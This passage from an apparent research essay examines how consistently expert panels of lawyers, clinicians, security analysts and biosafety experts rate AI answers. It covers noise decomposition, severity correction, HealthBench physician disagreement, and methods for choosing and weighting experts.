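*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement among lawyers who rated AI answers. Its test, LEGIT, gives a model the facts of a real Korean case and asks it to predict the court's decision. The rubric for each case lists the issues the court dealt with. In one case, a beneficiary sues an insurer for payment after a death, and one issue is whether the death had an external cause, such as choking, or resulted from an existing illness. The lawyers mark whether the model's answer raises each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion.

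Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers rated answers to 44 cases, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.87. Lee and colleagues calculated alpha from total scores out of ten, which can hide disagreement about individual issues. All issues in a case carry equal weight, so a lawyer who credits only the first issue gives the same total as one who credits only the second. Half of the ten points also depend on whether the model predicted the court's final order, which leaves lawyers little room to disagree.

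In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), two legal experts agreed more often on whether AI answers were correct than on whether they were relevant. The experts rated 150 answers to questions about contracts, first on a five-point scale and then statement by statement. They agreed on correctness 77% of the time with the first method and 88% with the second. On relevance, which included whether anything important was missing, they agreed 53% and 54% of the time.

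These appear to be plain percentages with no correction for chance. For the 19 questions about co-promotion agreements, the reported 0.579 is 11 matches out of 19. The correction matters because usually more than 90% of the researchers' AI answers were fully correct. Two experts who each gave full marks to 85% of the answers at random would both do so for 72% of them, so 77% agreement on correctness may be little better than chance. Only 48% of the answers were fully relevant, so agreement by chance would be much less common on relevance. The gap between 77% and 53% therefore doesn't show that the experts were better at judging correctness than relevance.

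Splitting the answers raised agreement on correctness for eight of the twelve types of contract and lowered it for one, while agreement on relevance rose for six and fell for five. With this method, an answer lost marks for correctness only if an expert found a specific false statement, and both experts could check each statement against the contract. This may have raised agreement partly by making full marks more common.

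Lawyers can't settle what is relevant by reading the contract. In the paper's example, a user asks about payment terms, and the marked-up answer loses credit for omitting that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. A lawyer advising the customer might consider that essential, while one who took the question literally might not expect the answer to include it. Enguehard and colleagues likewise say agreement was low because relevance depends on the task and the profession has no standard for it.

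Agreement was lowest on whether a simplified text kept its legal meaning. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students, not practicing lawyers, rated 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms that GPT-4 had rewritten in simpler French. They placed each rewrite in one of three ranges on a ten-point scale, from "off-track" to "accurate", then took off a point for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact. Their scores matched only 26% of the time, and alpha was 0.10.

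The students seem to have formed two groups. Three often gave a perfect 10, while the other two were more likely to give a 1. The stricter pair may have made different assumptions about the rest of the contract, which the students did not see, rather than belonging to a different school of thought. Small changes of wording can also matter a great deal. In Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping "vehicle" and "automobile" could change what a policy covers. Whether it does depends on how a court would read the clause, and the students had no court decision to consult.

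LEGIT's lawyers compared each answer with a list of issues and conclusions that a judge had already settled, so they didn't have to decide what the law required. Their high agreement shows that lawyers can reliably check an answer against a legal authority. They might agree much less about a question that no court has decided.

A Thai study in Nagl's survey supports this explanation, because the same three examiners graded both kinds of question. They graded 15 bar exam essays, some written by candidates and some by AI models. Alpha was 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit but only 0.36 overall. Fifteen essays are too few for precise figures, but the difference is large.

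Other legal panels in the survey mostly fall between these extremes. Three experts who graded AI answers to Swiss law exams reached 0.49 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Attorneys who applied yes-or-no criteria to AI legal research reached a kappa of 0.64. Attorneys who scored AI answers with rubrics for JudgmentBench had a reliability of 0.44.

### Security experts and software flaws

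The best-documented disagreement among security experts is about software vulnerabilities. It shows how consistently they apply a familiar rubric, but not how they would judge a chatbot's reply.

The rubric is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many companies use to decide which flaws to fix first. The rater answers eight questions about a flaw, each with two to four options. The questions include whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires a user to do something, and how much damage it could do. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands: none, low, medium, high or critical.

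Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work, and had done so for 6.5 years on average, to score four flaws each. One of the flaws, in Adobe Acrobat, took effect when someone opened a malformed document. About 60% of participants classed the attack as local, because the document has to be opened on the victim's computer, and about 40% classed it as a network attack, because the document usually arrives over the internet.

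Another question, called "scope", is whether an attack could affect anything beyond the faulty component. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." With a 60 to 40 split, two users picked at random would agree 52% of the time.

The official guidance answers some of these questions. It gives the Acrobat flaw as an example and classes it as local. But the guidance is spread over three documents, and about 30% of participants had never read any of them. Participants who consulted the documents while scoring did better, whereas years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Hiring analysts with more experience would probably help less than putting the guidance where raters will see it.

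### When experts disagree with themselves

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. That share ranged from about a third for one flaw to more than half for another.

If every participant had been equally likely to change any given rating, about 68% of them would have changed at least one. The inconsistency therefore seems to have been widespread rather than limited to a few careless people. The group as a whole did not become stricter or more lenient, since 27 ratings went up and 24 went down. The severity bands exaggerate some changes, because one different answer can move a score into another band, but they also hide changes within a band.

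Much of this inconsistency looks like noise, although some participants may have learned something in those nine months and changed their minds for good reasons. Two analysts with identical views who each wavered this much would still disagree with each other about as often as each disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Wavering may also account for some of the disagreement among the Stanford psychiatrists, who rated each answer only once.

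### Chemical and biological safety experts

Three experts in chemical and biological safety, who did rate AI output, agreed much more closely. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models might help someone who wanted to cause harm. An AI grader did most of the scoring, and the experts checked it by independently scoring 50 conversations for how well the model had kept to its limits and 50 answers for how useful they would be to such a person. They didn't know which model had written each one.

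The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single expert was 0.912 for the conversations and 0.853 for the answers. When the experts instead gave each item one of three verdicts, kappa was 0.71 for the conversations and 0.68 for the answers.

One expert was consistently stricter, scoring the conversations 51.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 62.9 and 62.1 for the other two.

The ICC that Jin and colleagues used counts such a difference in strictness as disagreement. It still reached 0.912, so the conversations must have varied a great deal. The three averages imply that the underlying scores had a standard deviation of at least 21 points. As in VERA-MH, the raters were often distinguishing clearly good behavior from clearly bad behavior.

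This is thin evidence for a whole field, because it comes from three people who rated 100 items with one project's rubrics. All of the material concerned chemistry and biology, so it doesn't show how cybersecurity experts would rate AI answers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 people who work in security and IT to rate the risks at an invented company. The AI models in that study also rated those risks, and nobody rated the models' answers.

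### Comparing the professions

The table shows the lowest and highest values of Krippendorff's alpha for each profession in the main studies so far. The CVSS study is missing because it used a different statistic.

| Raters | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −0.203 (boundaries and disclaimers) | 0.83 (empathy, with four answers side by side) |
| Lawyers and law students | 0.10 (preserved legal meaning) | 0.87 (match with a court's decision) |
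| Chemical and biological safety experts | 0.80 (keeping to limits) | 0.82 (usefulness for causing harm) |

Agreement ranges from almost none to very high among both clinician panels and lawyer panels, so knowing a panel's profession would hardly help to predict its alpha. The safety experts' narrow range means little, because it comes from one panel and two questions.

How much raters agree seems to depend more on the question than on their profession. The law students whose agreement was 0.10 on legal meaning reached 0.55 when they sorted the same passages into 18 types of clause. The raters and texts were the same, so profession can't explain the difference. It can't explain the Thai examiners' results either.

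The effect of the scale is less consistent. In the German exams, the spread was much smaller with a point scheme, but fewer levels or a more detailed procedure do not guarantee agreement. CVSS users split 60 to 40 on a question with only two options, and the law students hardly agreed despite their careful system of deductions, but the safety experts agreed well using scores out of 100. A scale probably helps most when it includes instructions for the cases raters would otherwise dispute and the raters have read them.

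A wide spread of answers helps to explain the safety experts' high ICCs, just as a narrow spread lowered the Stanford psychiatrists' ICCs for harm. But spread doesn't account for everything. The CVSS users who changed their own ratings rated the same flaws both times, so a different mix of flaws can't explain the changes.

None of these studies had different professions rate the same answers with the same rubric, so profession could still have some effect of its own. Profession also influences which questions a panel has to answer. One panel may judge whether instructions would work in a laboratory, which is close to a question of fact, while a panel of psychiatrists may have to judge how a stranger will take a sentence. A company that gives both panels the same number of raters may get much more reliable scores from one than from the other, even if all the raters are equally competent.

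## Finding out why a panel disagrees

A company whose experts disagree could hire more of them, adjust their scores, rewrite the rubric or decide whose view to follow. Each remedy helps with some causes of disagreement but not others, so the company needs to know the cause before it chooses one.

### Four causes

Four causes could explain most of the disagreement described so far. First, a strict rater may score every answer lower than a colleague does but put the answers in the same order. Second, a rater may be inconsistent and give the same answer different scores on different days. Third, raters may lack information about the user or interpret a vague criterion differently, and so judge different situations without realizing it. Fourth, raters may belong to different schools of thought, in which case they would still disagree if they were consistent and had all the facts.

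The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors drew similar distinctions in their book *Noise* and in a newspaper essay about it, *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). The essay describes a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

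Some of that difference is level noise, meaning that some judges are harsher than others overall. The rest is pattern noise, which arises because judges are harsh about different things. A review of the book, Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, gives the example of a lenient judge who is extremely severe toward repeat offenders, while another judge is harsh toward people who prey on the elderly. Pattern noise has a stable part, which comes from lasting differences like these, and a passing part called occasion noise, which comes from mood, fatigue or the weather. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula that connects them:

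system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Kahneman and his co-authors write that differences in pattern are usually the largest source of noise. The four causes roughly match their categories as follows.

| Cause | Kind of noise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Level noise | Adjust the scores or agree on a common standard |
| Inconsistency | Occasion noise | Average more ratings |
| Missing information or vague wording | Pattern noise, stable or passing | Supply the facts or rewrite the criterion |
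| Schools of thought | Usually stable pattern noise | Decide which view to follow, or keep both |

Missing information can produce either kind of pattern noise. If the case doesn't describe the user, a psychiatrist who always imagines a fragile user will be consistently cautious, while one who imagines a different user each time will seem erratic. A rater's school of thought can look like level noise, as Rater C's insistence on disclaimers did in the Stanford study.

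The word "noise" also doesn't suit disagreements between schools of thought. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability and gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. But two psychiatrists who disagree about whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is an AI may both understand the facts correctly. Calling their disagreement noise assumes that the profession ought to have a single answer.

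### A worked example

Suppose three raters score four chatbot replies from 1 to 10. Two replies are detailed and two are short referrals to a professional. One of each kind includes a disclaimer that the chatbot is an AI. In the first table, the raters rank the replies in the same order and differ only in how harshly they score.

| Aligned panel | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
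| Detailed, with disclaimer | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Detailed, no disclaimer | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Short referral, with disclaimer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Short referral, no disclaimer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In the next table, each rater has the same average as before, but the raters rank the responses in different orders. Rater A prefers short referrals, Rater B prefers detailed replies, and Rater C cares only about the disclaimer.

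| Crossed panel | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with disclaimer | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 |
| Detailed, no disclaimer | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4.33 |
| Short referral, with disclaimer | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5.67 |
| Short referral, no disclaimer | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4.33 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Each score is the sum of the overall average, an amount for the reply, an amount for the rater, and a residual, which is whatever is left over. For example, Rater A gave the short referral with a disclaimer an 8 in the crossed panel. The overall average is 5, Rater A averages 1 point above it, and this reply averages 0.67 above it. These add up to 6.67, so the residual is 1.33. Adding up the squares of each amount over all twelve scores shows how much of the variation comes from the replies, the raters, and the residual.

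| Source of variation | Aligned panel | Crossed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 60 (88%) | 5.3 (10%) |
| Raters | 8 (12%) | 8 (14%) |
| Residual | 0 (0%) | 42.7 (76%) |
| Total | 68 | 56 |

Correcting for severity means subtracting 1 from each of Rater A's scores and adding 1 to each of Rater C's. This removes all disagreement in the aligned panel, where all three raters now give the replies 8, 6, 4 and 2. In the crossed panel, the same correction leaves Raters A and B four points apart on every reply. Removing the remaining disagreement would take a separate correction for every score, and with twelve corrections for twelve scores an analyst could produce any result.

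Averaging the crossed panel's scores doesn't settle the dispute either. The preferences of Raters A and B cancel out exactly, so the averages reflect only Rater C's preference, and the two replies with a disclaimer score highest. A developer who trained on these averages would teach the chatbot to add disclaimers, although two of the three raters gave them no weight and nobody had decided that disclaimers should matter most.

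In the aligned panel, the correction makes everyone's scores comparable by moving them to the panel's average level, but it doesn't show that this level is the right one for safety.

### Correcting for severity in practice

Real raters seldom all score the same answers, so their averages depend partly on which answers they happened to get. Researchers often use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe, P(k) is the probability that a rater gives score k, and:

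log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score k

A stricter rater is less likely to give any answer the next higher score. The thresholds show whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the model to correct the scores that 15 people gave to news summaries, most of them written by AI. On plain averages, T5 scored higher than any other AI model. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback overtook it, partly because strict raters had scored some of their summaries. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers had to fit the correction separately to each AI model's summaries, which makes the corrected scores harder to compare. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

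The method needs raters to score some of the same answers. If one group of psychiatrists rates only GPT-5's answers and another rates only Claude's, nobody can tell whether a low average comes from a worse model or stricter psychiatrists. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with enough answers in common to connect all the raters.

The method also usually assumes that each rater is equally strict about every answer, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. The crossed panel breaks this assumption, so the model would fit its scores badly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) argue that analysts should treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

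A difference in pattern can easily look like a difference in severity. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) cut off the second half of users' last messages in conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench test. Two independent clinicians then judged whether 50 AI answers dealt appropriately with the missing information. One approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74%, for a kappa of 0.47. These figures imply that the second clinician was more lenient in 11 of their 13 disagreements, which looks like a simple difference in severity.

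But the difference came entirely from messages that broke off in the middle of a word. The stricter clinician approved 42% of the 38 answers to those messages, and the other approved 68%. On the remaining 12 answers, the stricter clinician approved slightly more, 83% compared with 75%. Twelve answers are too few to show a real reversal, but the stricter clinician may simply have expected a chatbot to notice that a message was incomplete. A single correction for severity would hide this possible disagreement about what a chatbot should notice.

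### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench has enough ratings to separate some of these causes at a large scale. Each case in the data Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed consists of a conversation, an AI answer and one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. The 34 criteria cover matters such as emergency referrals, hedging and asking for more context. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, and no case had more than five.

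Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the physicians' marks into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, a share that measures how harshly each one marks overall. Correcting for harshness would therefore change little, and when Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in marks because answers met some criteria more often than others. But it accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so disagreement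 was not much more common on some criteria than on others.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it also includes real differences between the answers. Their calculation has no separate term for the answer being judged, so if two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference counts as unexplained. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, illustrate the same problem with an imaginary set of 100 statements. Everyone agrees that 60 are plausible and 40 are not, yet the labels have a standard deviation of 0.49 across the statements.

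The published figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians judge each case, the variance within cases is half the share of disputed cases, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the physicians' general severity, disagreement makes up around 60 of the 81.8 percentage points, which is still the largest part. The other 22 or so reflect differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

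Borgohain and Mariathas could predict very little of the disagreement among physicians. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A numerical representation of the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than guessing. Physicians split more often over middling answers than over clearly good or bad ones, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

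### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest clue came from a smaller set of 8,526 cases in which a separate group of physicians recorded whether the user's prompt contained uncertainty. They distinguished uncertainty that more information could remove, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, from genuine medical uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
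| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). One possible reason is that physicians can agree on how an answer should describe an unsettled medical question.

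The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement would remain after better prompt design. That is right, but better prompts could prevent more disputes than one would expect from the 3.4% figure. If cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing were disputed only as often as cases with no uncertainty, this set would have about 31% fewer disputes. The share of variation explained is low because the type of uncertainty predicts disagreement poorly in any single case. Physicians agreed 72% of the time even when context was missing or phrasing was ambiguous.

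The 31% figure holds only if the missing information causes the disagreement, which the study doesn't prove. Physicians may have disagreed because they judged these prompts by more controversial criteria. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30%. Developers also leave information out of some prompts on purpose, to test whether a model asks for it. Adding the information would ruin that test, so it would be better to tell raters what a good answer should do without it.

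### Why schools of thought may still exist

The physician's share of 2.4% reflects only how much physicians differ in average strictness, so it doesn't show that individual outlook hardly matters. In the crossed panel, all three raters could have averaged 5 and still ranked the replies in conflicting ways. The raters' share would then have been zero, and the whole conflict would have been in the residual.

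HealthBench's data can't show whether physicians disagree because they belong to different schools of thought or because they are guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the physicians belong to one school and half to another. The schools give opposite verdicts on 30% of cases, with each school stricter equally often, and agree on the rest. Two physicians chosen at random come from different schools half the time, so they disagree on 15% of cases. Now suppose there are no schools, and every physician guesses on that same 30% of cases. Two physicians still disagree on 15% of cases. In both versions, each disputed case has one "met" and one "not met", and physicians do not differ in average severity.

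With a larger panel, the two explanations are easy to tell apart. If the panel were split into schools, members of the same school would always agree, while members of different schools would disagree on 30% of cases. If physicians were guessing, every pair would disagree on about 15%. But HealthBench has about 17,000 possible pairs of physicians, so if the cases were spread evenly, each pair would have judged only about two in common.

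Borgohain and Mariathas found a hint of stable differences between physicians. When their analysis allowed for each physician being stricter about some criteria than others, the share of variation attributed to the criterion fell by half. This suggests that roughly 8% of the variation came from physicians' strictness about particular criteria, more than three times as much as from their general severity. These differences could come from schools of thought or from how individual physicians read the wording.

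HealthBench may also leave out some disputes between schools. Its physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion, not whether the criterion was good. Stanford's Raters A and C could agree that a reply has no disclaimer but disagree about whether it needs one.

### Data that would reveal a school

To find schools of thought, a study would need many physicians to judge the same cases, and to judge some of them again later. Without repeat ratings, a guess can look the same as a firm conviction. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency might account for 20–40% of the unexplained disagreement in HealthBench. This is a guess, because no HealthBench physician judged a case twice. They based it on a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision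 making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for surgeons. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the surgeons' opinions changed when they considered the case again.

Researchers could then group the physicians by their pattern of judgments. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) measures how often each pair of raters agrees on the items both rated, then groups raters who tend to agree. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* gives each group its own scale, so the same text can count as more severe for one group than for another. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) groups raters by descriptions of their values, which works even if they have no items in common. These value-based groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size, so a panel balanced by age or sex could still miss an important division.

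Researchers developed these methods largely for topics such as hate speech and political opinion, and the methods may work less well on small panels of experts. Some also require the analyst to choose the number of groups in advance, and will then produce that number of groups even from random ratings. To test whether the groups are real, researchers should check whether a physician's group predicts how that physician judges new cases.

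### A diagnostic procedure

A developer with an ordinary panel can look for the four causes in the following order.

1. Have each rater judge a random sample of answers again, after long enough to have forgotten the original verdicts. The sample should include answers on which the panel agreed, because using only disputed ones would exaggerate the inconsistency. If raters disagree with one another on 30% of answers and with themselves on 12%, the remaining 18 percentage points come from lasting differences. If the two figures are equal, the developer should collect more ratings per answer and need not look for schools. The repeat ratings of software flaws described earlier show that even experienced analysts can be very inconsistent.

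2. Add the missing context to a random half of the disputed answers, or clarify the criterion for them, and have the panel judge all the disputed answers again. The unchanged half is needed for comparison, because some disputes disappear on a second rating by luck. Two raters who had been guessing would agree half the time on their next attempt. Only the extra agreement on the improved half is evidence that the context or wording helped.

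3. Compare the raters' averages on answers they have all judged, separately for each kind of answer. If one rater is stricter by a similar amount throughout, correct the scores and decide how strict the standard should be. If the gap disappears or reverses for some kinds of answer, as it did for Afrasyab's clinicians, a single correction is the wrong remedy.

4. Interview the raters about the disagreements that remain. Interviews come last because people can give a persuasive reason for a verdict that they would reverse next week. Show two raters a pair of replies that they ranked in opposite orders, and ask each what would change their mind. A rater who names a fact about the user is pointing to missing information, so the developer should return to step 2. A rater who names a principle, as the Stanford psychiatrists did, may belong to a school of thought. To test this, write new replies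 that differ only in the disputed feature and give them to several raters who say they share the principle. In the crossed panel, removing a disclaimer should lower Rater C's score by four points, along with the scores of anyone from the same school, and leave Rater A's and Rater B's scores unchanged.

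## Choosing which experts to ask

Ratings can only reveal a school of thought that has a member on the panel. If the Stanford researchers had recruited three psychiatrists who thought like Rater A, the panel would probably have agreed about disclaimers, and the ratings would not have shown that some psychiatrists consider them essential. A developer therefore needs a list of likely schools of thought before it recruits anyone.

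### Listing the schools before recruiting

An easy way to start choosing experts is to look for conflicting professional guidelines. In Levine v. Rosen, a Pennsylvania malpractice case, a patient complained that her doctor had not ordered a yearly mammogram. The American Cancer Society recommended yearly mammograms for women over fifty, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists only recommended having them "regularly". According to *Gala v. Hamilton* (FindLaw), a later opinion from the same court, the judges accepted this conflict as proof that many respected physicians supported each view.

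A developer can make the same comparison by collecting guidelines from the countries it serves and noting where two of them would lead to different replies to the same message. This won't find every school of thought. Jafari and colleagues point out that the frameworks psychiatrists use to assess risk deal with long-term care by human clinicians, not with isolated replies from an AI. Many questions about chatbots also have no official guidance yet.

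Pilot interviews can fill some of the gaps. The developer could show a few replies to people who do different work, such as an emergency psychiatrist, an addiction counselor and a school psychologist, and ask what would make them reject each one. The developer could end each interview by asking who in the field would disagree most with the interviewee, and interview that person next. When several interviews in a row produce no new position, the list is probably good enough to test.

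The developer can check whether others share an interviewee's view by sending a short survey of contested cases to a few dozen professionals who weren't interviewed. Each case includes replies that differ only in the disputed feature, as in the diagnostic procedure above. If no respondent shares the view, it may be a personal habit, although a small survey can also miss a rare school of thought.

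### Four ways to choose a sample

Once it has a list, the developer has to choose people, and its method determines what it can claim about their answers.

| Method | How it works | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Ask whoever is easy to reach | These people gave these judgments |
| Random | Draw names by lot from a professional register | About this share of the profession holds each view, within a margin of error |
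| Stratified | Divide the register by specialty or region, then draw at random within each group | The same, plus comparisons between groups, including small ones |
| Maximum variation | Choose people who differ as much as possible | These views exist and lead to these judgments |

The audience poll of psychiatrists and the Upwork panel described earlier were convenience samples. The Stanford panel was closer to a maximum variation sample. Random sampling is the best way to represent a profession, but only if most of the people drawn take part. If 1,000 randomly chosen psychiatrists are invited and 150 accept, the sample is largely self-selected.

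Maximum variation sampling is a good way to find the schools of thought in a profession, but it measures their size poorly. Suppose that 60% of psychiatrists are safety-first, 30% are engagement-centered and 10% are culturally informed, and that a reply would satisfy 90% of the safety-first group, 40% of the engagement-centered group and 10% of the culturally informed group. Across the profession, 67% would approve the reply (0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 10), but on a panel with equal numbers from each school, only 47% would. A developer that required a majority of the panel to approve would block a reply that two thirds of psychiatrists accept.

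Weighting each school by its real size would correct the figure, but the developer would need to know those sizes. Professional registers list specialties and addresses, not schools of thought, so the developer can't use them to stratify by school directly. It could instead send the contested cases to a random sample of the register, use the answers to estimate how common each school is, and then recruit the panel from the people who answered.

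### Recognizing an expert from outside

The staff who recruit a panel usually can't judge claims about psychiatry or contract law themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a field than most people, and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it.

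Novices can look at five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, what others think of their expertise, their interests, and their track records. Arguments are hard to use because many of their premises are esoteric, Goldman's term for claims that only a specialist can check. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as weak evidence of greater expertise, and warns that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than a more knowledgeable one. A recruiter would be less likely to reward a confident manner in a written exchange between two candidates than in an interview.

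Counting experts can mislead because their opinions may not be independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. When experts X and Y both endorse a claim, the odds are multiplied by:

[P(X endorses, if true) / P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses after X, if true) / P(Y endorses after X, if false)]

Suppose expert X endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. X's endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true now has a 67% chance. If expert Y is equally reliable and independently endorses the same claim, the odds double again and the chance rises to 80%. But if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's endorsement doesn't change the odds, and the chance would stay at 67% even if ten such experts agreed.

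*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that this principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower who chose a leader carefully provides some evidence that the leader is reliable. A recruiter still has good reason to ask where panel members trained and whose work they rely on, because ten psychiatrists from one training program may add much less than ten from different programs.

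Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats a degree or license as a form of agreement, since the people who award it confirm that the candidate has learned what they consider fundamental. A license helps exclude impostors, but it can't show which of two licensed psychiatrists is right when they disagree.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can check. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't.

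### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their track records. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes it in detail.

1. The organizers write calibration questions about quantities in the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organizers know them already or soon will. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts answer them no better than other people and their scores don't predict performance in their own field.

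2. For every calibration question and every question of real interest, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.

3. The organizers score each expert's statistical accuracy. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's 90% range. An expert whose ranges were honest and accurate would miss three or more only 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The score is a probability of this kind, so a low score means that bad luck is an unlikely excuse.

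4. They also score how informative the expert is. A narrow range scores higher than a wide one.

5. They multiply the two scores. Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise.

6. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get a weight of zero. The others get weights in proportion to their combined scores, and the organizers average their forecasts using those weights.

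7. Finally, the organizers check whether the weighted panel does better on the calibration questions than a panel in which everyone counts equally.

In one application, nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species brought by ships had done to the Great Lakes. Their 13 calibration questions were about figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. Only two experts received any weight, about 65% and 35%, based on their combined scores of 0.124 and 0.068. The most accurate of the nine had given the least informative estimates, while the least accurate had given the most informative ones. Weighting the experts this way gave the panel an accuracy score of 0.928, compared with 0.044 when all nine counted equally.

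Established experts often do badly on such tests. Across 33 studies, only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Colson and Cooke also cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of their peers matched experience and publication records but not performance.

When researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence, though it comes from the method's inventor, and none of the studies had later data on the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane also describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

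For AI safety, the method suits forecasts that a developer can check. A panel could estimate how many of 1,000 users who receive a certain reply will open the link to a crisis line within a day. Security experts could estimate how many listed flaws attackers will exploit within three months. But Colson and Cooke warn that nobody may be good at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behavior. The developer would at least learn this from the calibration questions. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert scored above 0.05.

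The method can't score opinions about whether a chatbot should keep reminding a distressed user that it is an AI, because no later observation will supply the true value that step 3 requires. If the developer used the majority's answer instead, the score would measure conformity, and a minority school of thought could end up with a weight of zero. Skill at predicting clicks on a crisis link also doesn't give someone better judgment about what users are entitled to know.

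### How courts decide which opinions count

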